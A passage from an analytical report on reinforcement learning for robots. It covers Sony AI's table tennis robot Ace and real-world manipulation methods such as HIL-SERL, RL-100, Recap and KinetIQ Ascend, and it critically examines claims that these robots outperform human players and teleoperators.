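In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals, with licensed umpires refereeing. JST's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026) defines the elite players as people who had more than ten years' experience, had appeared in national tournaments, and trained for about 20 hours a week. The professionals played in Japan's professional league.

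Against the elite players, Ace won three of five matches and seven of 13 games. It lost both matches against the professionals, winning one of seven games. Bezmalinović, in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, reports the professional result as one win in seven matches, which overstates Ace's performance.

The difference matters because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A player who wins 55% of points, with each point independent of the others, will win about 69% of games, 77% of best-of-three matches and 82% of best-of-five matches. Ace won seven of 13 games, which suggests that it was roughly level with the elite players, not clearly better.

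Ace also scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together scored eight from theirs, a net gain for Ace of about two points every three games. A genetic algorithm produced Ace's serves, so this advantage is evidence for automated search in a simulator, but not for RL.

Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 revolutions per second. DeepMind's robot returned about 60% of topspin balls at 80 radians per second, less than a fifth of that spin. But spin in table tennis can exceed 160 revolutions per second, so Ace's result covers less than half the range of spins possible in the game.

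In December 2025, Ace faced four new opponents and beat both elite players and one of the two professionals, Mayuka Taira. This was its first match win against a professional. Sony AI calls it the first "game" won, but Ace had already won a game against a professional in April. Two elite players who had faced Ace before, Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka, also played in December. Sony AI's announcement counts only the new opponents, so it doesn't show whether experience against the robot helped.

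### Eight professionals in 2026

In March 2026, Ace played three new professionals, Miyuu Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi, with outside umpires and beat each of them at least once. Sony AI later published scores for all of Ace's matches against professionals from February to April, including internal tests without outside umpires. The table combines two sessions against Shiomi, and the points shares come from adding up the published scores.

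| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches, Ace–opponent | Ace's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's 5 | 2–0 | 70% |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | 3–0 | 68% |
| Shiomi | Women's 32 | 5–1 | 61% |
| Nagao | Women's 195 | 3–0 | 62% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 1–2 | 55% |
| Okano | Men's 179 | 2–0 | 77% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | 1–1 | 52% |
| Ono | Men's 296 | 0–3 | 37% |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, winning 13 of 14 against women but 4 of 10 against men. It won 7 of the 10 matches with outside umpires.

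Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals with Japan's team, lost to Ace on 21 April. She thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Ace's wins over Hirano and Kihara, ranked 31st and 26th in the world at the time, give some support to her estimate for women. Her estimate for men looks too high, since Ono beat Ace three times without losing a game and has never ranked above 296th.

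World rankings were a poor guide to how players did against Ace. It won a larger share of points against Hirano and Kihara than against the two lower-ranked women, and it decisively beat Okano, who has ranked well above Ono. A player's style may matter more against Ace than against other people. There were so few matches, though, that a good or bad day could also explain some of the differences.

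The 2026 matches were best of three. The two matches against professionals in April 2025 must have been best of five, because they included seven games in total. The shorter format gives an underdog a better chance, although most players faced Ace two or more times in a row. Four games ended 11–10, including the one that decided Igarashi's win, whereas the standard rules require a two-point lead.

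All eight professionals were also new to Ace in their first matches. DeepMind's robot had always won the first game against beginners and intermediate players, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspected this was because people were still getting used to it. Ryuzaki may have needed time to adjust too. If Sony AI lists the matches in order, he lost the first one 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two. However, Shiomi had the most practice and still lost both matches after returning three weeks later.

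### Cameras, reactions and strength

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told O'Brien that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques" (*Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, 2026). He thought a person with two eyes had little chance against a robot with cameras all around the court.

Ace's view of the ball is an advantage. Dürr called its ability to read spin superhuman. Ace measures spin from the ball itself, whereas a person has to judge it largely from the opponent's stroke, which a good player can disguise.

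Reaction time matters more in table tennis than in drone racing. The fastest shot Ace returned in April 2025 travelled at 19.6 metres per second. At that speed, a ball crosses the 2.74-metre table in about 0.14 seconds, less than an elite player's reaction time. A player who stands further back has slightly longer, but still has to start moving before seeing where the ball is going. Ace can track the first part of the ball's flight and adjust its swing before the ball arrives.

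Ace also gives its opponents fewer cues than a human player would. Taira said it was impossible to sense which shots Ace disliked, because it shows no emotion. Hirano found that it moved into position early, stopped and then hit, which made the direction of the shot hard to predict. The policy may have learned some of this positioning, but the advantage of having no facial expressions doesn't come from skill at table tennis.

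Strength explains less of Ace's success. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien that it would be easy to build a machine that fired balls too fast for anyone to return, and that the team had tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to an athlete's. The April 2025 figures support this, since Ace's own fastest shot was 16.4 metres per second. By 2026, Ace matched the professionals' shot speeds but still could not produce as much spin.

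Testing Ace with fewer cameras, or with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds, would show how much its sensors and reactions contribute. Other table tennis robots have a similar advantage in sensing. In August 2026, a humanoid called Expedition A3 rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in an exhibition at the World Humanoid Robot Games. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) says the humanoids playing table tennis there relied on ten cameras around the table and had none of their own. Swift, by contrast, carried all its sensors on board.

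### How much came from learning?

The Forpheus robot, from the Japanese company Omron, keeps up long rallies with skilled players using physics models instead of learned control. Dürr's claim to O'Brien that nobody could hand-program a robot to play table tennis is therefore too strong if it includes friendly rallies. But Forpheus is mainly meant to help people practise, and returning a cooperative partner's shots is much easier than beating an opponent. Reinforcement learning has the better record in competitive play.

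Sony AI attributes most of Ace's improvement after April 2025 to retraining. The team enlarged the policy to about 4.5 million weights and the value function to about 51.5 million, and added shots from matches against professionals to the training. It also rewarded Ace for moving early towards the place where it would hit the ball. But the hardware changed over the same period, so the match results don't show how much of the improvement came from retraining. The base became more than four kilograms lighter, two joints got stronger motors, and ball detection became slightly faster.

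Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, also attributed much of Ace's lead over earlier robots to its hardware. He said none of the past attempts had "a robot that was as good, or tracking ..." He is probably right, given that DeepMind's robot lost many points because it misread spin or could not get its paddle low enough.

### Winning a rally and planning a match

Stone divides the game into skill (how to hit a shot), tactics (which shot to play in a rally) and strategy (how to plan a whole match). The April 2025 version used RL mostly for skill, and Stone said its tactics and strategy could still improve. Ace chooses shots partly at random, which makes it hard to predict, but that is different from spotting an opponent's weak backhand and playing to it. DeepMind's weaker robot did have simple rules for exploiting such weaknesses.

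Takenaka, who has won and lost against Ace, found a weakness in its returns. When Takenaka served with complex spin, Ace returned the ball with complex spin, but a simple "knuckle" serve, which has little spin, drew a simpler return that was easier to attack. Dürr acknowledged that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and said the team was working on this.

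Ace also tends to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to step back. This habit emerged in training, and Dürr thinks it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. Other mistakes came from the simulator, which overestimated air resistance on very fast balls, so some smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team discovered the error only when Ace began to play harder shots against stronger opponents.

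## Assembly and handling tasks: policies trained on the real robot

A policy that practises on the physical robot, unlike Ace, can't pick up errors from a simulator. A few hours of practice are now enough for tasks such as plugging in a memory card. These tasks also allow the most direct test of whether a policy can outperform its teacher, because the person who records the demonstrations controls the same arm as the policy.

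### How HIL-SERL learns from a person

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, a system that learns from camera images on one or two robot arms. The Berkeley group included Sergey Levine, who had led the PR2 work, and *Science Robotics* published the study in 2025. Training a new task takes five steps:

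1. An operator steers the arm remotely to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A network learns from these to recognise success, usually with more than 95% accuracy. Its output is the reward: 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while RL updates its policy. Half of each training batch comes from human data and half from practice on the robot.
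4. If the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator briefly takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and twists in all directions. The system adds these corrections to both sets of data.
5. The operator steps in less often as the policy improves and, by the end, not at all.

The learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen, including a person's. DAgger trains the policy to copy each correction, while HIL-SERL estimates how much reward the correction leads to, so its policy can drop anything the operator did slowly or clumsily. To control the gripper, HIL-SERL uses the same method as DQN, with three possible actions (open, close or stay).

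Luo and colleagues warn that if the operator takes over for a long time and completes the task, the value function will overestimate how well the policy performs, presumably because it counts the person's success as the policy's.

### Twelve tasks and a hundred trials each

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each task in the table. The imitation policies' success rates varied much more from task to task, as did both methods' average completion times.

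| Task | Training | Success, imitation | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM card into its slot | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| SSD onto a motherboard | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| USB plug from table to port | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
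| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Handover between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Timing belt onto pulleys, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Jenga block out of a tower, with a whip | 1.25 h | 8% | not reported | not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The training times are short, although the timing belt took much longer than the 1 to 2.5 hours stated in the paper's abstract.

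For ten of the tasks, the imitation policies learned from the same number of attempts and about as many corrections, using a version of DAgger. Jenga and pan-flipping happen too fast for anyone to correct usefully, so the imitation policies for those tasks learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. More demonstrations didn't help with flipping, where the success rate was 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

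RL therefore made much better use of similar human effort. In imitation learning, copying errors can build up, as Ross and Bagnell showed, and training doesn't reward a policy for being faster than its examples. The discount factor in RL rewards speed. In the RAM task, it made a success after 4.8 seconds worth almost three times as much as one after 8.3 seconds.

The policies also learned to recover from mistakes. When the dashboard panel jammed, the two arms lifted it clear and tried again. The USB policy let go of a badly held plug and gripped it again, because a poor grip made a later reward less likely.

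Luo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with less human help. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, its success rate was zero on all three. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100% for flipping, 48% for the RAM card and zero for the dashboard.

Each policy was also narrow. The RAM card started in the gripper, in a position that varied by a few centimetres. When the robot assembled a whole motherboard, scripted movements linked the separate skills. Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

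### Faster than a copy of the operator

Luo and colleagues describe the cycle times as "super-human" on almost all the tasks. But their main results compare HIL-SERL with imitation policies, and an imitation policy can be much slower than the person it copies. One that inserts a RAM card only 29% of the time probably pauses and misses before it succeeds.

The paper's one hint of how fast the operators were is that Luo and colleagues assume about 10 seconds per human attempt when estimating how long it takes to collect examples for the success detector. HIL-SERL averaged 5.4 seconds, so it may well have been faster than its operators on most tasks. But the 10 seconds is a round number for planning, not a measurement. A person holding a RAM card just above its slot could probably push it in by hand within a couple of seconds.

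### RL-100 adds practice in two stages

A year later, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) did measure human performance in *RL-100*. Their system learns a policy by imitation, then improves it with RL, first mainly from stored data and then through live practice. The eight tasks include folding towels and boxes, unscrewing a nut and pouring nuts from a cup.

The imitation stage trains a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a movement. The operators recorded an average of 126 demonstrations per task, which took just under two hours.

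In the second stage, the program learns a value function from all the data so far and uses it to calculate the advantage A of each recorded action. It then changes the policy to increase

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

Here ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip keeps that ratio within ε of 1. If ε were 0.2, making a good action more than 20% more likely would not increase the objective any further. This keeps the new policy close to actions for which there is data. The program also tests the updated policy in a learned model of the task and rejects the update unless the predicted value rises by at least 5%. The robot then runs the improved policy and adds the new attempts to the data, and the cycle repeats.

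The third stage applies the same formula to new attempts on the robot to remove the remaining failures. The table shows averages over the eight tasks. The imitation policy and RL-100 both used three-dimensional camera data.

| Stage | Robot attempts | Hours | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 126 demonstrations | 1.9 | 67.8% |
| RL mainly from stored data | 572 | 6.8 | 91.8% |
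| Live RL | 403 | 5.3 | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the second stage. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials, including 250 in a row for towel folding. Fourteen hours per task is far more than HIL-SERL usually needed, but some of these tasks are longer. The imitation policy that used ordinary images took 65 seconds to fold a box, and the fastest RL-100 policy took 41. Part of that gain came from faster computation, because the fastest version produces each movement in one step instead of ten. The ten-step version took 46 seconds.

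The policies generalized to some changes but not all. The pouring policy succeeded in 90% of trials when water replaced the nuts, without retraining. With a different container, it succeeded in only 60%, even after further training.

RL-100 also made orange juice for customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. The robot had learned to place half an orange on the juicer and remove the squeezed half. It pressed the lever by replaying a movement recorded while someone guided the arm. This is good evidence of reliability in a new place, although we would also expect a person selling juice to get through a shift without many failures.

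### Five bowlers

In the bowling task, the arm pushes a small curling stone along a very smooth surface towards six pins 60 centimetres away. An attempt succeeds only if all six pins fall. The robot succeeded in 25 of 25 attempts and the human players in 14 of 25. If both sides were equally good, a gap that large in the robot's favour would arise by chance only about once in 8,000 matches.

*Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) reports five human players, so they averaged five attempts each. The paper's account of the match doesn't mention how much they had practised. The robot had learned from 100 demonstrations and then made 462 attempts. Five casual players are a weak standard for a task that depends so much on repetition.

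The bowlers may have pushed the stone by hand instead of using the robot, since the captions on the project page, *RL 100*, list "Robot vs. Human" separately from "Robot vs. Human teleoperation". If so, remote control didn't slow them down, but the robot still had different hardware. Its tool was a half-ring made to fit the stone with 4 millimetres to spare, and an industrial arm can repeat a movement more exactly than a hand.

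The imitation policy already outperformed these players before RL, succeeding in 40 of 50 trials (80%) compared with their 56%. RL then raised the success rate to 100%.

### The expert who recorded the demonstrations

The block-pushing race is a better test of whether a policy can surpass its teacher. The robot uses a stick to push a T-shaped block into a slot that leaves 3 millimetres of clearance on each side. While the policy completed 20 trials, the expert who had recorded its demonstrations completed 17 by remote control, and a novice completed 13.

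The novice and the final policy used the same arm. Most of the final policy's advantage came from RL, since the imitation policy succeeded in only 64% of trials and took 658 steps on average, compared with 322 for the final policy. Ignoring resets, the imitation policy would have completed about six trials in the same time, far fewer than the novice.

But a lead of 20 to 17 over one expert is small. The block starts in a random position, so some attempts take much longer than others. If the length of an attempt typically varies by half its average, chance could easily shift the ratio between the two scores by 16%, which is close to the policy's 18% lead. The policy had also trained for more than 15 hours, while the demonstrations took two hours to record.

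The paper's abstract states that RL-100 matches or surpasses expert teleoperators in completion time, but the main text includes a timed comparison with an expert teleoperator only for block pushing.

### What remote control costs a person

Lei and colleagues note that remote control adds delay and favours slow, cautious movements, and they give this as a reason for policies to aim to do better than the demonstrations. These handicaps also make the demonstrator easy to outperform.

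Controlling a robot remotely is hard partly because the operator can't feel what it touches. A person fitting a RAM card by hand feels it catch on the edge of the slot and tilts it slightly. A SpaceMouse doesn't transmit that force, so the operator has to judge it by eye. On this task, the HIL-SERL policy received force measurements from the robot's wrist as well as images from two cameras there, so it could sense contact that the operator teaching it could not feel.

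In block pushing, the policy received only three-dimensional camera data and the arm's joint angles, so, like the human operator, it could not feel the block. But the operator had to control the arm through an interface, while the policy commanded it directly.

In the studies described in the introduction, experienced operators took at least 28% longer than people working by hand. If the gap were only 28% for block pushing, the expert would have completed about 22 trials by hand, two more than the robot. The real gap may be much larger. Most people could probably slide a block into a slot in a few seconds, while the robot's attempts during training took about 35 seconds each, including resets.

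Beating a teleoperator therefore shows that the policy controls the arm better than a person can through that interface. This is valuable to a company that would otherwise pay someone to steer the robot. Showing that a policy is more skilled than people would require comparing it with people who have practised the task and use their own hands. Neither HIL-SERL's results nor the block-pushing race includes that comparison.

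### How much human help is still needed?

HIL-SERL needs somebody to watch the robot and correct it during training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AutoSERL, which replaces that person with rules based on a single recorded demonstration. AutoSERL checks the arm's position against a section of the demonstrated path, which moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from this section and the nearest point on it lies ahead, the program steers the arm back. If the arm stalls near the object, the program moves the arm to a safe position and replays that part of the demonstration.

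AutoSERL learned six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon, and succeeded in all 50 trials of each. The table shows how many minutes of training each system needed to reach that level. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Spoon | 35 | 70 |
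| Drawer | 45 | 45 |

Everything started in the same place each time, which makes it easier to rely on one recording. When Liu and colleagues moved the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres in a separate test, AutoSERL still learned more reliably than a system given 20 demonstrations and no corrections.

The program normally stops guiding the arm once the policy can succeed with fewer than ten interventions. When Liu and colleagues left the guidance on for the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined. The demonstration helped at first, but staying close to it eventually held the policy back. On the plug task, a policy trained from a 99-step demonstration needed 54 steps. The researchers had deliberately recorded a poor demonstration, so this doesn't show that the policy would beat a skilled operator.

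AutoSERL still needs a person to mark which attempts succeeded, as does RL-100 on every task except block pushing. RL-100's two RL stages averaged 975 attempts and about 12 hours of robot time per task, so a person still has to spend many hours on "autonomous" practice. Lei also describes resetting the scene after each attempt as a bottleneck.

In *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), programs written by AI coding agents took over some of this work. They checked whether each attempt had succeeded and, where possible, had the robot reset the scene. Sorting Lego bricks and inserting a cable required no human labels, but a person still checked the labels when the robot put earbuds into their case. People also chose which steps the robot should practise. The system started from a large pretrained model, the subject of the next section.

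Live corrections remain common on harder tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still starts with 20 demonstrations and relies on an operator with a SpaceMouse. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a HIL-SERL-style method on a robot that drives around while using its arm. About half an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate only from 39.2% to 42.5%. Small errors in where the robot stopped became large errors at the gripper. The paper's own method let the arm's corrections depend on those of the wheels and trained the value function to prefer the operator's actions. It reached 75%, and human corrections made up at most a fifth of the data.

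## Improving general-purpose robot models by practice

HIL-SERL and RL-100 produce a separate policy for each task, so the policy that inserts a RAM card can't fold a towel. A vision-language-action model handles many tasks with one network and takes a written instruction specifying the task. Since late 2025, several companies have used reinforcement learning (RL) to make such models faster and more reliable at particular tasks.

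### Why general models start by copying people

In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the boom in general-purpose robot models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a large network that already handled text and images and trained it to output robot actions. Such a model has learned what a coffee cup looks like before it controls an arm.

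Physical Intelligence's π0.6 works in a similar way. A network with about four billion weights takes in the instruction and up to four camera images, and outputs the next step as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller part with 860 million weights then produces one second of movement as a chunk of 50 actions.

Imitation suits a network of this size because the operator's action supplies a training target at every recorded moment, while RL may get only one success or failure from an attempt lasting several minutes. Many RL algorithms also use the probability that the policy assigned to each action, as in RL-100's ratio ρ. This probability is hard to calculate for models like π0.6, which turn random noise into a movement over several steps. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* still describes supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default and says RL from deployment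 became practical at scale only recently.

According to Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a company post, a robot can easily learn from demonstrations alone to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

### How Recap labels good and bad actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, the accompanying paper, describe the company's method for adding RL, called Recap. One round has three steps:

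1. The robot attempts the task several hundred times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network, the value function, learns from all the data so far to predict how many time steps remain until the task is finished. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
3. The program calculates the advantage of each recorded action and adds a line of text to the model's input: "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. The model then learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, given their labels.

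When the robot works on its own, the label is always "Advantage: positive", so the model produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

The reward is −1 for every time step, so the value V is minus the predicted number of steps left. Over N steps, the advantage is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the robot is about to pick up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. The value function predicts 3,000 more steps, or 60 seconds. One second later, the robot has a good grip and the prediction is 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot is one second ahead of the earlier prediction. If it had gripped the portafilter at a bad angle, the prediction might have risen to 3,400, for an advantage of −450. The grasp would get a negative label even if the failure didn't come until much later, when the robot tried to insert the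 portafilter.

The performance difference lemma implies that a model that mostly repeats better-than-average actions can outperform the average of the people and earlier policies that produced the recordings. It could even outperform every recording by combining a fast grasp from one with a fast insertion from another. Recap is less suited to finding movements missing from the data, because new ones come only from randomness in the model's output and from the operator's corrections. Amin and colleagues call this approach to exploration "relatively naïve".

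### Shirts, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on a two-armed robot with simple grippers. The table compares the final version of the model with the version before practice, which had already learned from demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | Throughput | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | up by about 50% | above 90% |
| Button-up shirts | 500 s | more than doubled | below 90% |
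| Double espresso | 200 s | more than doubled | above 90% |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | doubled | about 90% for folding and for labelling |

The failure rate fell by about half on the button-up shirts and the espresso. The company's post says that practice also more than doubled the espresso success rate, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If the success rate had more than doubled and ended above 90%, failures would have fallen to less than a fifth of their earlier rate.

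The T-shirt policy practised without human corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts. The box task used 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with corrections, and throughput fell after the first round before it doubled. If every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit, one of these rounds would take 160 hours of robot time. Practice can also correct a particular mistake. The model often folded T-shirts with the collar facing down when they started in a certain position, and two rounds of 600 attempts raised its success rate from that position to 97%.

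The paper also reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making. According to the company's post, the robot made drinks for 18 hours, from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night. The robot also folded laundry for over two hours in a home it had not seen before, and assembled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a factory. These runs show that the final models can work for long periods, but without similar runs from before practice, they don't show how much of that endurance came from RL.

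None of these tests compared the robot with a person. According to the post, the robot folded 50 new items in the home. If it did this during the run of over two hours, each item took more than two minutes on average, much longer than most people need to fold a shirt. Physical Intelligence mentions "superhuman performance" only as a possible eventual result of practice.

In April 2026, the company released a general model that needed no separate RL training for each of these tasks. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model matched the practised versions and had higher throughput on the varied laundry and the boxes. The data still has to be judged. The new model receives information about each recorded attempt, which lets it learn from poor recordings without copying their faults, much as Recap's labels do. Since October, outside companies have been able to apply to fine-tune the latest models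 on their own data, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

### Should poor actions stay in the data?

A simpler alternative to Recap would be to delete the poor actions and copy the rest. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues tried a similar method, which gives poor actions little weight in training. The policy succeeded reasonably often but was slower, and its throughput was far below Recap's. They also tried a version of PPO, the standard algorithm behind RL-100's clipped formula, but had trouble getting it to improve on the starting model at all.

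*ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, provides a comparison from outside the company. A humanoid with dexterous hands had to wipe writing off a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. The researchers compared their method with Recap, filtered imitation, and a version of DAgger that copies every human correction.

Training the robot to copy every correction made it perform worse than training it only on the original demonstrations. An operator who takes over a humanoid mid-task first has to match its pose, and often hesitates or pulls the hand back, so the policy learned to hesitate too. Recap has a similar weakness because it labels all corrections as positive. For this test, the researchers adapted it to give an automatic positive label only to the part of each correction after the operator had adjusted.

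ROVE uses the same kind of labels as Recap but lets the value function judge the corrections too. It also makes the value function more optimistic. Suppose that half the recordings from some situation need 20 more seconds and the other half need 60. An ordinary value function predicts the average, 40 seconds. ROVE gives more weight to errors on one side:

loss = w × (target − V)²

The weight w is τ if the outcome was better than predicted and 1 − τ if it was worse. With τ = 0.9, a prediction of 24 seconds minimises the loss. An action that leads to a 30-second finish then looks poor, although it is better than average.

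ROVE had the highest average success rate. Its lead over filtered imitation is the most informative result. Both methods used the same value function to judge the data, but filtered imitation deleted the poor actions and ROVE kept them, so the result supports keeping them. ROVE's lead over Recap is harder to interpret because the two methods differed in both their value functions and how they labelled corrections.

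Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster (30 trials per policy). Across both tasks, successes rose from 26 to 42 out of 50, which is too large an increase to put down to luck. Smaller gaps between methods could easily be due to chance.

### RLT: practising only the hardest seconds

Recap retrains the whole model, which takes a lot of computation. RLT, the March 2026 method behind the Ethernet experiment in the introduction, trains only two small networks, which can update hundreds of times a second.

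Xu and colleagues first compress the large model's internal representation of the camera images into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". They do this much as the slot-car program compressed its images. One of the two small networks, the critic, then estimates the value Q of a proposed movement. The other, the actor, receives the RL token, the arm's own readings and the movement ã that the large model proposes. It learns to output a movement a that minimises

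−Q(x, a) + β|a − ã|²

Here x stands for the RL token and the arm's readings. The first term favours movements with a high value, and the second penalises departures from the large model's proposal. Removing the second term hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried. An actor that always receives a proposal could simply copy it, so they withhold the proposal in a random share of the training examples.

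The actor plans ten actions at a time, covering a fifth of a second. This helps because the reward comes hundreds of steps after the attempt begins, and a value function that looks ahead only one step at a time is slow to carry information about the reward back to earlier steps. In the comparison on the Ethernet task, HIL-SERL chose single actions at 50 per second and failed to learn, although it had mastered a USB plug task in its developers' own tests.

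Each task began with one to ten hours of demonstrations. Practice then took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. For the Ethernet plug, the 15 minutes of data took two hours to collect, including resets. A person marked the attempts, chose when the small networks took over from the large model, and sometimes corrected the robot.

RLT raised the success rate on the hardest part of driving a small screw from 20% to 65%. The large model was already fairly reliable at plugging in the charger and the Ethernet cable, and RLT mainly made it faster at those tasks, by a factor of about three.

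The company published a comparison with the speed of human demonstrations for only one of the four tasks, the Ethernet task. DAgger reached a similar success rate on that task but gained much less speed, because it learns from the operators' own movements. When the plug caught, the RLT policy kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it went in, a behavior missing from the demonstrations. The large model usually backed off and tried again.

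But the policy was typically only about 1.6 seconds faster than the teleoperators. The whole task, from picking up the cable to plugging it in, takes at least 30 seconds, so the faster insertion alone would save at most about 5% of the operator's time.

### KinetIQ Ascend: days of practice on a humanoid

Humanoid, a London company founded in 2024, announced its own method in mid-2026. Its technical report, *KinetIQ Ascend*, sets a target of 99.9% success "at human or superhuman speed". The robots practise around the clock on real hardware, using PPO with a reward that depends mainly on success and a discount factor that encourages speed. An attempt ends early if the force on the wrist becomes too great, so the policy also learns to avoid hard collisions.

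In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot models to learn first by large-scale imitation and then, instead of practicing on real robots, by RL in simulators based on real scenes. Humanoid develops its algorithms in simulation but trains the final policies on the robot, so that they learn with the motors and objects they will use.

The company Humanoid makes the robot faster than its demonstrations by playing the model's planned movements at a higher rate. This alone made the robot perform worse, because the arm began to pull away before the gripper had closed. Humanoid raised the rate in steps, from 60 frames per second to 75 and then 90, and used RL to correct the timing after each step. In one run, the average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.4 at the first increase and then recovered.

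| Task | Practice | Successes per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 291 → 412 rings | 60% → 67% of grasps |
| Handing a bottle to a person | 3 days | up by 85% | 80% → 98% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | 4 days | 122 → 279 totes | 78% → 99% |

These are the company's own figures, and The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) presents them as company claims. Humanoid did run about a tenth of the practice attempts with the old policy as a check, because conditions on a real robot drift. In one run, the average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy had improved just as much, so the rise was not evidence of progress.

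### Does more practice lead to 99.9%?

Humanoid says more robot time alone will close the gap to its reliability target. Its evidence is that the real robot's learning curve has so far followed the curve in simulation, which later reaches 100%.

That is encouraging but falls well short of proof. The exact success rate for the totes was 98.9%, so failures would still have to become about 11 times rarer to reach 99.9%. The remaining failures may come from things the simulator leaves out, such as a worn gripper or two totes stuck together. If so, the curves could separate at the high success rates the company needs. Showing a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence would also take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, or almost 11 hours of tote lifting, not counting resets.

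Other companies claim even higher success rates. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, runs RL across a hundred robots and reports 99.99% success on an electronics production line, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. A comparable test of that rate would need about 30,000 attempts.

### Gains on objects the robot did not practise

In the handover task, the robot practised only with water bottles, but its throughput rose by 40% with snack cans and by 13% with small soft bags. Neither object was new to the robot, which had learned from demonstrations with both before RL. Practice on the bottles seems to have improved a way of grasping that also works for the similarly shaped cans. The bags need a different grasp, and the robot was already good at picking them up.

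The results with the rings are weaker evidence of this kind. Humanoid applied RL only to picking the rings out of the bin, but the robot also got faster at carrying them to the conveyor. At least part of that gain must come from the higher playback rate, which speeds up every movement, including those the robot hasn't practised.

RL also left other skills intact. The model could still follow an instruction to use its left or right arm, although it had not practised this during RL. This matters for a general-purpose model because practice on one task could damage its ability to do others.

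### One and a half times as fast as whom?

Humanoid states that the ring policy reached 1.5 times the speed of its demonstrations, but this figure is the playback rate, 90 frames per second against 60. The full cycle, from picking up the rings to returning for more, became about 1.4 times as fast, falling from 27.2 to 19.5 seconds. The 27.2 seconds was the imitation policy's time, not that of the people who recorded the demonstrations.

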